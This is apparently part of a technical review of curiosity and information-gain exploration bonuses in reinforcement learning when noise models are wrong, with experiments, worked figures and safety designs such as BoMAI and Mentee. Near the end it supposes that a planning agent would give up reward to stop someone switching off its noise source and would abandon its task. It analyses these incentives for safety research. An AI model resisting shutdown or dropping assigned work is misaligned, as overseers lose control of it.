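One experiment added a source of noise to Mountain Car, a control task in which an agent has to rock a car with a weak engine out of a valley. The researchers removed the usual reward, placed three rewards at random locations and gave the agent a second control. Whenever this control's value was above zero, the car's true state froze and the agent saw random numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers divided the possible states into 100 bins and measured coverage, the share of bins the agent visited during training, over five runs.

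| Bonus | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1 |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 34.9 |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5 |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0 |
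| Metric-based novelty | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 | 63.6 |
| Prediction error in features the agent controls | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 85.9 |

With noise, the ensemble lost 30 percentage points of coverage and learning progress lost 9. If the ± figures are standard deviations, these losses differ by about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that noise hurt the ensemble more. Which of the two explores better with noise is much less clear, because their final coverage differs by only 6 points, less than one standard error. A gap of that size would need about 27 runs of each to reach two standard errors.

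Some of the drop in coverage may also be unrelated to the bonus. An agent that sets the second control at random, equally often above and below zero, would freeze the car on half its steps, so it would probably cover less ground even without any preference for noise. The comparison doesn't include such an agent, so we can't tell how much of the ensemble's drop in coverage comes from attraction to noise and how much from freezing the car by chance.

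The Aleatoric Mapping Agent covered only a third of the bins even without noise. Something other than noise therefore caused most of its poor coverage, and its later fall to 13% isn't good evidence against subtracting a learned noise estimate.

### Flickering walls and random photographs

Hou and colleagues also used a three-room 3D maze in the MiniWorld simulator, with 2,176 states that an agent can visit. One version has a wall that flickers with random pixels, and in another, the agent sees a random photograph instead of the maze when it stands idle. Across ten runs, agents rewarded for learning progress visited an average of 1,434 states with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents using any other method. The other methods did worse with noise than without it, particularly with the photographs.

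Learning progress covered an average of 1,347.6 states over the three versions, which implies about 1,269 in the version without noise. The flickering wall seems to have raised the method's coverage by 13%. It's hard to see why noise would help a method whose bonus is designed to ignore it, so the increase may be due to chance or some other change to the maze. The method's average lead over the runner-up is only 7.6%, so I would not rely much on the ranking.

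The Atari tests used far more runs, with 128 random seeds. The noise came from an idle action that replaced the screen with a random photograph. Learning progress had the best score in four of six comparisons, and noise changed its score by −3.9% in Space Invaders, −4.7% in Up'n Down and +0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The metric-based bonus had the best Space Invaders score without noise but lost all of it with noise. These agents also received the game's own reward, which can hide a persistent bonus by outweighing it.

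In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues tracked the learning-progress bonus. It fell gradually as the agent ran out of new places, then jumped at around 20 million steps when the agent entered an unfamiliar region. A bonus should behave this way, but the experiment tested sparse rewards, not added noise.

### Information gain with a learned noise level

The best measurements of expected information gain come from Caron and colleagues. In the regression example described at the start, an ensemble that learned the noise variance at each point estimated low expected gain where the noise was strong. Expected gain and predictive entropy were high in similar regions when the noise was constant, and differed only when it varied.

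They then added noise to Mountain Car, keeping it constant in one version and making it stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley in the other. The car moved at random, and every 64 steps they updated the ensemble and recorded three possible bonuses. Expected information gain fell towards zero at nearly the same pace in both versions. Predictive entropy and prediction error levelled off at higher values, and entropy stayed higher when the noise varied.

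This experiment is direct evidence that a bonus can fade under heteroskedastic noise, which the proof does not cover. However, the networks could represent the changing variance, so the experiment only shows what happens when the noise model is adequate. The car also moved at random, so the bonus did not influence the data. An agent that follows its bonus could collect a much less balanced sample.

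A further experiment let the agent plan with the bonus, in 20 runs of 1,000 steps for each condition:

| Noise | Runs solved with expected information gain | Runs solved with predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Varies with the state | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Constant | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Expected information gain was clearly the better bonus, but the results don't show that resistance to noise is the reason. With constant noise, the two measures should lead agents to much the same places, yet agents using expected gain already solved seven more runs. Varying the noise widened the lead by only three runs, which could easily be chance.

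Caron and colleagues also compared ensembles with Gaussian processes on a chain of 50 states. The Gaussian processes, which give a full posterior, explored only marginally better. The ensemble's approximation seems to have hurt exploration little in that task, but a simple chain is not a demanding test of whether an ensemble separates noise from ignorance. Planning with information gain also worked well in their maze tasks, but those have no added noise source.

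### Taxis on a noisy road

Danino and Shimkin (2025), in *Ensemble-MIX*, found a case in which noise dominated the ensemble's disagreement. Two taxis on an 8-by-8 grid deliver passengers in relay, with the first taking a passenger to a handover point and the second continuing to the destination. Each handover and each delivery earns 10 points. Whenever both taxis are on a busy road in the middle, they gain or lose a random number of points, drawn from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and scale 8. The standard deviation is 11.3 points, more than the reward for a delivery, but the noise doesn't change the taxis' expected score.

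Each taxi had an ensemble of tables that estimated future reward. As training went on, the road accounted for a growing share of the variance between the tables and of two other measures of disagreement, while the handover and destination cells, where the taxis had something useful to learn, accounted for less. Taxis that explored by variance or disagreement earned less reward. Adding more taxis increased the disagreement on the road, and the pattern also appeared with other noise distributions and other grids.

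A constant step size could explain this. If each table learned from its own samples with a step size of 0.1, the formula for the floor gives a lasting variance of 128 × 0.1/1.9, or 6.7, which is a standard deviation of 2.6 points, a quarter of the reward for a delivery. Initial disagreement would fade everywhere, and the floor on the road would make up a growing share of what remained. But the road's share would also grow if disagreement there kept falling, only more slowly than elsewhere.

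Part of the disagreement may come from real change rather than noise. The value of a cell depends on what the other taxi does, and the other taxi is also learning, so the value the tables are estimating changes, as a drifting temperature does.

Danino and Shimkin saw a similar effect with neural networks in a game where agents cooperate to surround prey. They made the agents choose more randomly by raising a temperature setting from 2 to 6, and the variance across the ensemble rose by 44%. Greater randomness also changes which states the agents visit, so some of the increase could come from a real lack of data.

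They then tested variance as an exploration signal on three StarCraft battles and a car-following task. In all four, agents that explored by variance scored slightly lower than agents with the same ensemble and no exploration signal. The gap was clear in one battle (0.82 compared with 0.88), but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in the other three tasks. A variance bonus can therefore be worse than none, though the evidence is weak outside that one battle. These ensembles predict value, and may behave differently from the ensembles in the other experiments, which predict the next state.

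### World models in 2026

Bhaskara and Wang compared several bonuses in a grid world where half the cells show a fixed pattern and half show fresh random pixels. The agent's aim is to train an accurate world model. One bonus rewarded the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. When that network received the random pixels, every visit to a noisy cell looked new, and the agent sought out noise just as it did with ordinary prediction error. Another bonus, which compared the current error with a baseline from a single sample, gave spurious reward on noisy cells and could do worse than moving at random.

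A bonus based on visit counts fades at the same rate for every cell, whether or not there is anything to learn there. Late in training, an agent using it spent 58.7% of its time in the learnable half, but the model's error stayed between 5.5 and 5.9. The best of the simpler methods spent only 52.8% of its time there and reached an error of 2.2. Time spent away from noise is therefore a poor measure of learning, even in this simple environment.

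*EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses a bonus that could be vulnerable to noise. Its world model can generate many possible futures for the same action, and the bonus is the spread between them. The method treats samples from one model like predictions from the separate models in an ensemble. Even a perfect model of a fair coin would generate heads half the time and tails half the time, so the bonus would never shrink.

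The bonus makes more sense in the setting it was designed for, where the agent can't see the whole environment. If the futures differ only because the agent doesn't know what is behind a door, the spread disappears once it looks. The paper compares how often agents reach their goals, which would reveal a persistent bonus only if it were strong enough to keep the agent from the goal.

### Lower coverage does not prove a bonus floor

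Much of this evidence is about what agents did, which noise can change even when the bonus is right. Noise can waste steps, as when the car freezes, or hide information that the agent needs to act well. Even if a wrong bonus did reduce coverage, the reduction alone doesn't show whether the bonus was too large, faded too slowly or never faded.

Recording the bonus would separate these possibilities, but in most experiments that recorded it under noise, the agent did not act on it. In the digit tests, chance picked the starting image, and in the recorded Mountain Car test, the car moved at random. When agents did follow their bonus, the researchers usually reported coverage, success or score rather than the bonus. The taxi experiment comes closest to doing both, because it mapped disagreement during training and measured the effect of using it to explore.

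Short runs can also be misleading, because a mild failure can look worse early on than a permanent one. The table below compares three agents that estimate a single noisy quantity. The first has the correct noise level. The second has an exact posterior but underestimates the noise variance by a factor of 25, which inflates its realised gain. The third also has the correct noise level, but its ensemble learns from separate samples with a constant step size of 0.1, which keeps its expected gain from falling to zero.

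| Visits | Correct model (nats) | Noise underestimated (nats) | Constant step size (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.124 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0125 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00125 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.000125 | 0.026 |

After 100 visits to the noisy place, the bonus that will eventually fade is almost five times as large as the one that won't. It stays larger until about 490 visits, so anyone who ended the experiment before then would conclude that the wrong agent has the serious problem.

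The comparisons also change too much at once. Hou and colleagues compare whole methods, which differ in their networks and bonus scale as well as in how they treat noise. Caron and colleagues change the bonus and the noise but not the noise model. Each paper also tests a method that its own authors propose, and that method usually comes out best. Ensemble disagreement looked robust when its inventors tested it, but lost a third of its coverage when others used it as a baseline. The tasks differed, so these results don't contradict each other, but a comparison by people with no method of their own would be more convincing.

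All these agents act in games, mazes, simulated control tasks or small artificial environments. None is a language model, so applying the results to language-model agents would be speculative.

### An experiment that changes only the noise model

A better experiment would give copies of one agent different noise models and keep everything else the same. Joseph and colleagues already do part of this. All the methods they compare share the same type of world model, the same training procedure and, where they need one, the same ensemble, so they differ mainly in the reward. The proposed experiment would also fix the reward formula and change only the noise variance used in that formula and in the model's likelihood.

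The environment could have a quiet room and a noisy room, each with a fixed average outcome to learn, and a larger unexplored area beyond them. The noise variance would be 1 in the quiet room and 25 in the noisy one. Four copies of the agent would use different variances:

- the true variance for each room;
- a variance of 1 everywhere, which underestimates the noise in the noisy room by a factor of 25;
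- a single variance that the agent fits to all its data;
- a separate variance that the agent learns for each room.

In the first stage, every copy would receive the same transitions in the same order, so any difference between copies would have to come from the noise model. The researchers would record expected and realised information gain in each room after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 visits. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a bonus that is too large but fades normally would run parallel to the correct one, while a bonus with a floor would level off into a flat line.

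In the second stage, each copy would follow its own bonus. Comparing the two stages would show whether an agent's choices make its error worse, for example by filling its data with readings from the noisy room. This stage also needs a third room with a blank screen, where acting takes as many steps as in the noisy room but nothing unpredictable happens. If agents lose as much coverage to the blank screen as to the noisy one, the bonus is not the cause. Given the spread in the Mountain Car results, 30 runs per copy would be a reasonable minimum.

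It would also help to run both stages with an exact posterior and with an ensemble. With an exact posterior over one fixed average per room, the bonus should be inflated but still fade. If it levels off above zero only with the ensemble, that would suggest the training method is responsible. The researchers could then vary the step size, or give all the ensemble members the same batches, to find the cause.

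*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves a theorem that suggests one more check. When an agent decides whether to try an option with an uncertain reward, the correct exploration bonus never rises as observations become noisier, if the agent's current uncertainty and the other conditions stay the same. An agent with clean observations could always add noise to them and then act as an agent with noisier observations would, so noisier observations can't be worth more.

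That bonus measures future reward rather than nats, but in the thermometer example the expected information gain of a correct model also falls as the noise variance rises, given the same Gaussian prior and number of readings. The researchers could therefore repeat the first stage with the noise in one room set to 1, 5 and 25. If the bonus in that room goes up with the noise after the same number of visits, the increase can't be real information.

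## What does a bonus that does not fade do to an agent's behaviour?

An inflated bonus that fades makes the agent spend too much time on noise and return late to its task, but if the bonus never falls below some positive level, the agent may abandon the task for good. In many settings this only wastes time, but it becomes dangerous when collecting the bonus uses a lot of resources or risks permanent damage. Wrong models also undermine the guarantees of some theoretical designs for safe or highly capable agents.

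### How bonuses divide an agent's time

Suppose an agent with no task can visit 25 states, each with one fixed average to learn. The agent assumes that the noise variance is 1 in every state, which is true of 24 states, but the other has a variance of 25. The agent always visits the state with the highest average realised gain.

1. After n visits to a state, the average gain is about R/(2n), where R is the inflation factor.
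2. Each visit lowers the gain in that state, so the agent ends up keeping the gains roughly equal.
3. Equal gains mean that visits are proportional to R.
4. The noisy state's share is therefore 25/(25 + 24), or 51%.

With correct variances, the noisy state would get 4% of the visits. Over 10,000 steps, each quiet state gets 204 visits instead of 400. As in the two-room example, fitting one variance to all the data doesn't change the split. If the bonus falls as one over the square root of the number of visits, the shares are proportional to R² and the noisy state gets 96% of the visits.

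The 51% is the right share for a designer who wants to estimate every average to the same absolute precision, because after 10,000 steps the standard error is 0.07 in every state, noisy or quiet. It is wasteful if the noisy average matters no more than the others and a rough estimate of it would do.

A floor has a more drastic effect. Suppose the bonus in the noisy state stays at 0.053 nats, the floor of the drifting-thermometer model with K = 0.1, while the bonuses in the 24 quiet states are correct. Each quiet state's bonus is below 0.053 nats after ten readings, so after about 240 steps the agent leaves the quiet states and spends the rest of its time in the noisy one.

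The agent may still leave the noise for somewhere new, but only if the trip is short. With a prior standard deviation of 10 and a noise variance of 1, the first ten readings in a new room yield 3.45 nats. The agent could collect the same amount by staying with the noise for about 65 steps. If it plans to come back, it gains less by visiting a room more than 27 steps away than by staying.

### When a task can no longer compete

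Most agents also have a task. With a bonus weight η of 10, a floor of 0.053 nats adds 0.53 units of reward per step. If the agent can't collect the bonus while working, it will permanently give up any task that earns less reward per step than that. The table shows how many visits to the noisy state it takes before the task earns more than the bonus.

| Task reward per step | Correct model | Noise underestimated, R = 25 | Floor of 0.053 nats |
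|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 125 | about 6 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 417 | never |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1,250 | never |
| 0.01 | 500 | 12,500 | never |

The threshold is higher if the task is far away. Suppose the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step and has to walk 50 steps without reward to reach the task. The task must then pay nearly 0.9 per step to draw the agent away from the noise.

The agent may also work normally at first. A task that gives a reward of 0.3 per step and that the agent can learn from is worth about 0.3 + 5/n on the n-th visit, which exceeds 0.53 for roughly the first 22 visits. The agent then abandons the task because it has learned it, and a short test would end before this happens.

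The intermediate failure leads to relapses. Suppose an agent believes that a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and must flip it once on every trip to a task that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With a weight of 10, the expected gain from another flip is worth 1.93 when heads and tails are level, 1.26 when one leads by one, and 0.45 when one leads by two. An agent that looks only one step ahead will therefore stay at the coin and keep flipping whenever the lead is below two. Over 10,000 trips it stops there about 80 times, making three extra flips per stop on average. It stops only about 33 more times over the next 10,000 trips, but the relapses never end completely.

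### When do the agent's values return to those of its task?

Caron and colleagues state the condition in Corollary 3.2. They compare the expected discounted reward that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns from the task alone with the value of the same policy when η times the information gain is added at every step. Under the conditions of their convergence proof, the gain goes to zero as data accumulate, and the second value converges to the first.

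The corollary proves only that a fading bonus is sufficient, but the definition of the values implies that it is also necessary. For a fixed policy, the values with and without the bonus differ by the discounted sum of all future bonuses, multiplied by η. If the bonus is never negative, this difference vanishes only if the bonus goes to zero in the states that the policy keeps visiting. With a bonus floor of 0.053, η = 10 and a discount of 1% per step, the difference is always at least 53, while a task with a reward of 0.1 per step has a value of only 10.

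Wrong values do not always change behaviour. If the bonus has the same floor everywhere and the task never ends, every policy gains the same 53 units, so their ranking does not change. But if reaching a goal ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, even a uniform floor gives the agent a reason to avoid the goal, because it can collect 53 by never finishing.

### Handing exploration to a human mentor

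Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that should have no incentive to seek power in the outside world. Their Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent does outside can affect that reward.

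BoMAI is the mentor-guided agent mentioned earlier. The mentor, a second person, takes over for a whole episode with a probability of η times the information that BoMAI expects to gain about the world and the mentor's behaviour, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove three main results:

- BoMAI relies on the mentor less and less, although occasional spikes remain possible.
- In the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.
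- With a harsh enough penalty on models that use a lot of memory during an episode, BoMAI will probably settle on "benign" models, in which influencing the outside world does not help it earn reward in the current episode.

All three assume that the true environment is among BoMAI's world-models, and the first two also assume that the mentor's true policy is among its candidate policies. The third also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one, but it does not require exploration to end. A wrong model class therefore directly threatens BoMAI's safety argument, whether or not the mentor's exploration ever ends.

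The proof in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* shows where the first result needs the truth. It bounds the expected sum of the squared handover probabilities by

η × entropy of the prior / (prior probability of the true environment × prior probability of the true mentor policy)

If BoMAI considers a thousand equally likely environments and a thousand equally likely mentors, the entropy is 13.8 nats. With η = 1, the bound is 13.8 million, so the mentor could control all of the first 13 million episodes without exceeding it. As with the earlier bound on total gain, there is no limit if the prior probability is zero.

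For example, suppose every episode shows one flip of a fair coin, but BoMAI considers only deterministic worlds, with the prior over finite strings used earlier. After every head, it expects to gain 0.81 bits from the next flip. If η is 1 per bit, it then calls the mentor with a probability of at least 0.81. About half the flips are heads, so it calls the mentor in at least 40% of all episodes, forever. This would take up much of the mentor's time, but it would be no more dangerous than the mentor. The designers could also dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, but they would lose any guarantee of further improvement.

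A wrong model class can also make exploration stop too soon. When the class contains the true model, low expected gain limits how wrong the agent's predictions can be. The squared error in a predicted probability is at most the expected gain divided by the lowest posterior probability the true model ever has. With an expected gain of 0.000001 and a lowest probability of 0.001, the error is at most about 0.03. If the true model is outside the class, its probability is zero, and the agent can expect to learn nothing while still making bad predictions. Even when the true model is in the class, the agent can't calculate this limit, because it doesn't know which model is true.

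### A class broad enough to contain the truth

Cohen and colleagues defend the assumption by making BoMAI's class of world-models enormous. It includes every program that can run on a certain kind of abstract computer with a tape of random bits. The class can therefore represent noise, and it contains a true model of the world if a computer with access to random bits could simulate the world. They call this a "very weak assumption".

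*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* similarly defends an agent called Inq, which explores by itself. It proves that, in any computable environment, the value of Inq's policy approaches the best value possible from its current position, provided Inq doesn't become ever more farsighted. This result again depends on giving the true environment some prior probability.

This is a good defence of the theorems, but it gives little reassurance about agents that anyone could build. Inq gives less prior probability to environments that take longer programs to describe. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, its prior probability is roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound, which divides by that probability, is above 10³⁰⁰. Inq and the knowledge-seeking agent are also impossible to run because they consider so broad a class of environments. A practical version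 would need a much smaller class. The Inq paper suggests extending the idea to Bayesian neural networks, but their approximate posteriors can misclassify noise as ignorance.

Inq's exploration rule could turn a small floor into a large distraction. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, and at each step may continue one that started up to m − 1 steps ago. For each possible starting point, it takes the expedition's next action with probability

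min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected gain over the m steps )

Suppose η is 1, as in the paper's experiments, and a noise source that is always within reach falsely offers 0.053 nats per step. The total probability of exploring follows in three steps:

1. One-step expeditions contribute 0.053.
2. Two-step expeditions promise 0.106 nats, which exceeds their cap of 1/12. All longer expeditions also reach their caps.
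3. With m possible starting points, the cap for each length adds up to 1/(m(m + 1)). From m = 2 onwards, these caps total 1/2.

Inq would therefore take exploratory actions on about 55% of its steps, however much data it had.

### Exploration can be fatal even when it fades

Exploration can be unsafe even when the agent's model is correct. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that, like Inq, are guaranteed to approach the best possible value in every computable environment. They assume that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation because it would leave a capable agent able to do very little.

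The argument is that the agent can never rule out that trying some action once more will lead to maximal reward forever, so it must try everything infinitely often. If each try has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will. The exploration probability can still go to zero. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring.

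With a floor, the same danger arises much sooner. Suppose every exploratory step has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible accident. With the 1/t schedule, an agent explores about 14 times in a million steps and has a 98.6% chance of avoiding an accident. If it explores on 5.3% of its steps forever, its chance of avoiding one is 59% after 10,000 steps and practically zero after a million.

An agent that values information only for the reward it may bring can decide to stop exploring. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 but may at some point start giving 1 forever. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever start giving 1 is below 1%, which is too low to justify losing another 0.5 to try again. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring in such cases.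 With a false bonus of 0.53 per attempt, the agent would choose to try again every time.

They also propose Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor but plans further ahead than BoMAI. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher than its mentor, Inq and two other exploring agents, and handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps.

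This is reasonable evidence that a trustworthy mentor can prevent exploration accidents, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong. Mentee's candidate policies included random choices between permitted directions, so the mentor's policy was among them. If all the candidates had been deterministic, Mentee could have mistaken the mentor's random moves for something learnable. Mentee may also make a fatal mistake when acting without its mentor, and the paper claims only that Mentee's exploration is safe.

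### When sampling noise is more than a waste of time

An agent that watches a television forever is useless, but it may be safer than one that explores a building full of hazards. The harm from a bonus that does not fade depends on what each sample does. Suppose a laboratory robot earns the bonus by mixing two chemicals whose reaction is unpredictable. If every reaction uses up a scarce reagent or might damage the equipment, the robot causes harm by repeating it for a bonus that comes only from noise. The same applies if the samples are medical trials or requests for a person's time.

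The size of the floor determines how much harm the agent will accept for another sample. With a floor worth 0.53 per step, an agent with nothing better to do will give up any smaller amount of reward to get one. If each sample reduces its reward by 0.1, it would give up 100,000 units of reward for a million useless samples. A penalty for using resources helps only if it is larger than the bonus.

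An agent that plans ahead also has a reason to protect its access to the noise. With a discount of 1% per step, continued access is worth 53 units, so the agent would give up almost that much to stop someone switching off the source. With a correct model, access is worth less than 0.5 units after 1,000 readings. These figures are for an ideal planner, and a real agent might never discover that it can interfere.

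The evidence in these papers consists of proofs and simulations in small environments. None of the papers documents a deployed system that kept exploring because its noise model was wrong.

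## How can false information gain be detected and corrected?

False information gain doesn't improve predictions, so the most general way to detect it is to compare the gain an agent records with how much its predictions of new data improve. Several corrections can shrink the false gain or stop it from accumulating, but most either need a good estimate of the noise or sacrifice some real learning.

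### Does the gain improve later predictions?

The value of a reading can be measured with two copies of the agent's model:

1. Update one copy with the new reading and leave the other as it was.
2. Let both copies predict the same series of fresh readings, updating both after each one.
3. Subtract the updated copy's total log-loss from the other copy's total.

If the model is correct and enough readings would reveal the parameter, the average difference approaches the expected information gain as the series gets longer.

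For the thermometer with a flat prior, the average log-loss on the next reading after k readings is ½ ln(1 + 1/k) + R/2, plus a constant. The R/2 is the same for both copies and cancels, as do most of the logarithms. Over m fresh readings, a copy with n + 1 readings therefore beats a copy with n by

½ ln(1 + 1/n) − ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + m))

For large m and any inflation factor R, this is the gain of a correct model. The table shows the test applied to models from earlier sections.

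| Model | Average gain recorded for one reading (nats) | Average improvement in later predictions (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct noise level, 100 readings | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Noise underestimated, R = 25, 100 readings | 0.124 | 0.0050 |
| Fixed temperature modelled as drifting, K = 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble with a constant step size of 0.1 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Fair die with its face as a hidden state | 1.79 | 0 |

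The ensemble scores zero because its error has stopped shrinking, so skipping one update makes it no worse on average. The drifting model scores above zero because a copy that misses a reading gives the next few readings too much weight. Comparing the drifting model with one that has a fixed temperature shows more clearly that the drift is imaginary. Between readings 101 and 1,100, the drifting model's log-loss is about 25 nats higher, which is overwhelming evidence against the drifting model.

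The test needs a lot of data. An agent with R = 25 records an average information gain of 57 nats between its 10th and 1,000th readings, while its predictions of 1,000 fresh readings improve by about 2 nats. But the measured improvement has a standard deviation of about 25 nats between runs, so a single run may not show whether the gain is false. Averaging over 25 separate quantities would reduce the standard deviation to 5 nats. The readings must also be new to the model, because a network that has memorised noise predicts its training data well.

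Checking the noise level directly takes less work. If the agent assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 5, its 95% prediction intervals contain only about 30% of new readings. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) lists poor coverage of this kind as a sign of misspecification, along with prediction errors that fall mostly on one side. The designer has to check each state separately, or the test will miss the error in the two-room example.

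### Does the total exceed what the prior allowed?

Under the agent's own model, the chance of collecting at least K times the expected total gain is at most 1/K, as shown earlier. The agent can therefore test for false gain by keeping a running total of its gain, without fresh data.

The check has to use total information gain because single moments can look normal. Grünwald and van Ommen make this point with a fair coin and a model that contains only two biased hypotheses, where the posterior usually looks settled. The total after 10,000 flips averages 79 bits, which reveals the error because a total that large has a probability of at most 1.3% under the model.

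However, the test compares the gain with the model's own forecast, so it misses any model that forecasts endless gain. The agent that wrongly assumes drift passes because it forecasts about 530 nats from 10,000 readings and gains about 500. The agent that treats the die's face as a hidden state also passes, because it forecasts about 17,900 nats from 10,000 throws and gains exactly that amount.

A designer can close this gap by calculating the allowance for the question that matters instead of taking it from the agent's model. If the question is the value of one fixed temperature, the allowance for 10,000 readings is the 6.9 nats calculated earlier, so a total of 500 nats is clearly a failure. But if the temperature does drift, this allowance is wrong and exceeding it is a false alarm.

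To find the cause, the agent can choose observations for which the possible explanations predict different results. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* proposes a score called expected discriminatory information, which measures how well an experiment's data would tell two models apart. For example, repeated readings at one point separate noise from a rough function. To separate noise from drift, the agent could pause its readings for 1,000 steps. The temperature should have changed by about 3.3 degrees if the assumed drift is real and continues during the pause, and not at all if the temperature is fixed.

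### Learning the noise, or subtracting it

The most direct correction is to let the model learn a noise variance for each state. R is then 1 wherever the variance estimate is good, and noise-free points no longer cause the regression failure, because the model can represent both noisy and noise-free points. This correction does not help with the die, whose randomness the model has assigned to a hidden state, or with ensemble members that keep moving because of their step size.

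A variance estimate from only ten readings has a typical error of about 47%. This error is small compared with a 25-fold mistake, but the agent has no readings from states it has never visited, so the network has to extrapolate from other states.

The Aleatoric Mapping Agent from the digit and Mountain Car experiments uses a learned variance differently. It does not compute information gain. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard division of prediction error into noise, bias and variance. A curious agent should seek the variance part, which more data can remove, but it observes only the total. They consider direct estimates of epistemic uncertainty unsolved for high-dimensional data, so they estimate the noise and subtract it:

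bonus = average over the predicted values of [ (outcome − predicted mean)² − η × predicted variance ]

One network with two outputs predicts the mean and the variance. Here η weights the subtraction and is separate from the weight on the whole bonus. Training minimises the Gaussian log-loss described earlier, with an added weight λ:

½ (outcome − predicted mean)² / predicted variance + ½ λ ln(predicted variance)

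where λ controls how readily the network attributes error to noise. If the average squared error is V, this loss is smallest when the predicted variance is V/λ. The average bonus for pure noise therefore settles at

V (1 − η/λ)

With η and λ both set to 1, as in the paper's digit test, the bonus fades to zero. With η = 1 and λ = 2, a permanent bonus of half the noise variance remains, which is 12.5 for a variance of 25. With η = 2 and λ = 1, the bonus for the same noise is −25, and the agent avoids the noise even if it still has something to learn there.

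The method needs only one network instead of an ensemble, but such a network tends to include its own errors in its estimate of the noise. In the earlier example of a noise-free region where the mean is off by 3, the bonus is zero once the predicted variance reaches 9, although the agent has learned nothing about the region. The bonus works only while the predicted variance is below the squared error. It also fluctuates so much that it is a poor signal unless the agent averages over many predicted values. For a single Gaussian quantity with a variance of 25, the bonus averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 35.

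### Giving each observation less weight

A generalised version of Bayes' rule first raises the likelihood to a power w:

generalised posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 makes every observation count for less. For Gaussian noise with a fixed assumed variance s², using the power w has the same effect on the posterior as assuming a variance of s²/w. This multiplies the inflation factor R by w, so a power of 1/R exactly undoes the inflation. With R = 25 and 100 readings, a power of 1/25 lowers the average realised gain from 0.124 nats to the correct 0.0050.

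The agent must also use the adjusted noise in its forecasts. If it widens the posterior but still assumes the old variance when it predicts the next reading, its expected gain becomes ½ ln(1 + R/n), or 0.112 nats in this example. This would introduce a new error, because the expected gain was correct before the adjustment.

A single power cannot suit every state. In the rooms with noise variances of 25 and 1, an agent that assumes a variance of 1 everywhere needs a power of 1/25 in the noisy room and 1 in the quiet one. Using 1/13 in both brings back the errors of the pooled variance. Jewson points out more generally that a single power usually cannot give all parameters the right uncertainty. His review lists several ways to set the power, including calibrating it against the bootstrap and choosing it so that credible intervals contain the right value as often as they should.

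Grünwald and van Ommen use a different method called SafeBayes, which chooses the power by how well the individual hypotheses predict:

1. List candidate powers, starting at 1 and falling by a constant factor.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order. Before each outcome, compute the generalised posterior from all earlier outcomes.
3. Draw a parameter setting from this posterior and score its prediction by log-loss. The algorithm uses the average of this score over the posterior.
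4. Add up the scores and choose the candidate with the lowest total. If several tie, take the largest.

Step 3 scores hypotheses one at a time, whereas ordinary Bayesian practice scores their averaged prediction. That average can have an excellent log-loss even when the posterior is bad, as the regression agent showed. Scoring each hypothesis separately prevents a good average from hiding a bad posterior. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the power in the usual Bayesian way, it stayed close to 1 and the predictions did not improve.

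In the polynomial regression with noise-free points, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well, but it would not correct the thermometer example. With a flat prior, the estimate is the average of the readings for any power w, so the score after i readings depends on w only through the term 1/(2wi). This term is smallest at w = 1, so SafeBayes would choose that power and leave the 25-fold inflation unchanged. SafeBayes is designed to find hypotheses that predict well, but an exploration bonus also needs a posterior of the right width. In the regression experiments, the fixed-variance version of SafeBayes was also not competitive, because it depended on the assumed variance.

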